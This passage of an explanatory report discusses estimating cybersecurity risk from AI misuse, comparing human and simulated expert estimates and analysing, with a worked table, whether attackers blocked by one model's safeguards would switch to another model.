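The estimates with LLMs are much less reliable. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios and described their results as illustrative. They also used language models to simulate experts, since human experts may need up to a month of part-time work on one scenario. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. This disagreement matters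 more than the choice between the two baselines in the table, which changes the answer by a factor of about two.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their scenarios favour familiar kinds of attack, and their method probably understates the risk of rare, extreme losses. It also doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people may try an attack once it becomes easier. They hope to test the models by predicting the results of uplift studies in advance, which would be better evidence than agreement among experts.

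### Would a blocked attacker use another model?

The experts in these exercises assume that the attacker has a model with certain abilities. A company deciding whether to weaken its safeguards also needs to know whether the attacker could and would get the same help elsewhere.

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, of whom 2% would succeed without AI and 6% with either of two equally capable models. One company's safeguards block every attacker, and its rival has none. If the first company removes its safeguards, the number of extra successes depends on what the blocked attackers would otherwise have done:

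| What blocked attackers do | Successes with safeguards | Successes without them | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switch to the rival's model | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% switch and the rest go without AI | 48 | 60 | 12 |
| None switch | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| All switch, but using both models together would raise success to 8% | 60 | 80 | 20 |

Measuring the company's model against the riskiest one available assumes the first row. According to Williams and colleagues, that assumption holds only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them, can switch easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

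The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable. Attackers may choose a famous model over a more dangerous one they haven't heard of. OpenAI has promised to announce any weakening of its safeguards, which would help the public judge the decision, but attackers might also learn from the announcement where to look. Switching is probably easy in most cases, though moving from a hosted chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing power and technical skill. This obstacle most affects novices, the attackers many safety frameworks are meant to stop.

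They consider the third condition unlikely, citing Jones and colleagues (2024) on how attackers can combine models. One model might be better at planning and another at writing code. If so, even perfect switching would not make the second model harmless, as the last row of the table shows.

These ratings are judgements, not measurements of how often attackers switch. Researchers could measure part of this switching in a trial where everyone may use the internet and any public model. One randomly chosen group would also get the new model with its safeguards, and the other would get it without them. The difference between the groups would show what the safeguards prevent when people can look for help elsewhere. Volunteers might give up sooner than real attackers or search less widely, so the trial could overstate how much the safeguards achieve. Researchers would also have to repeat it as other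 models came and went, because a safeguard that is nearly useless while an unprotected rival is available can become valuable once that rival is gone.
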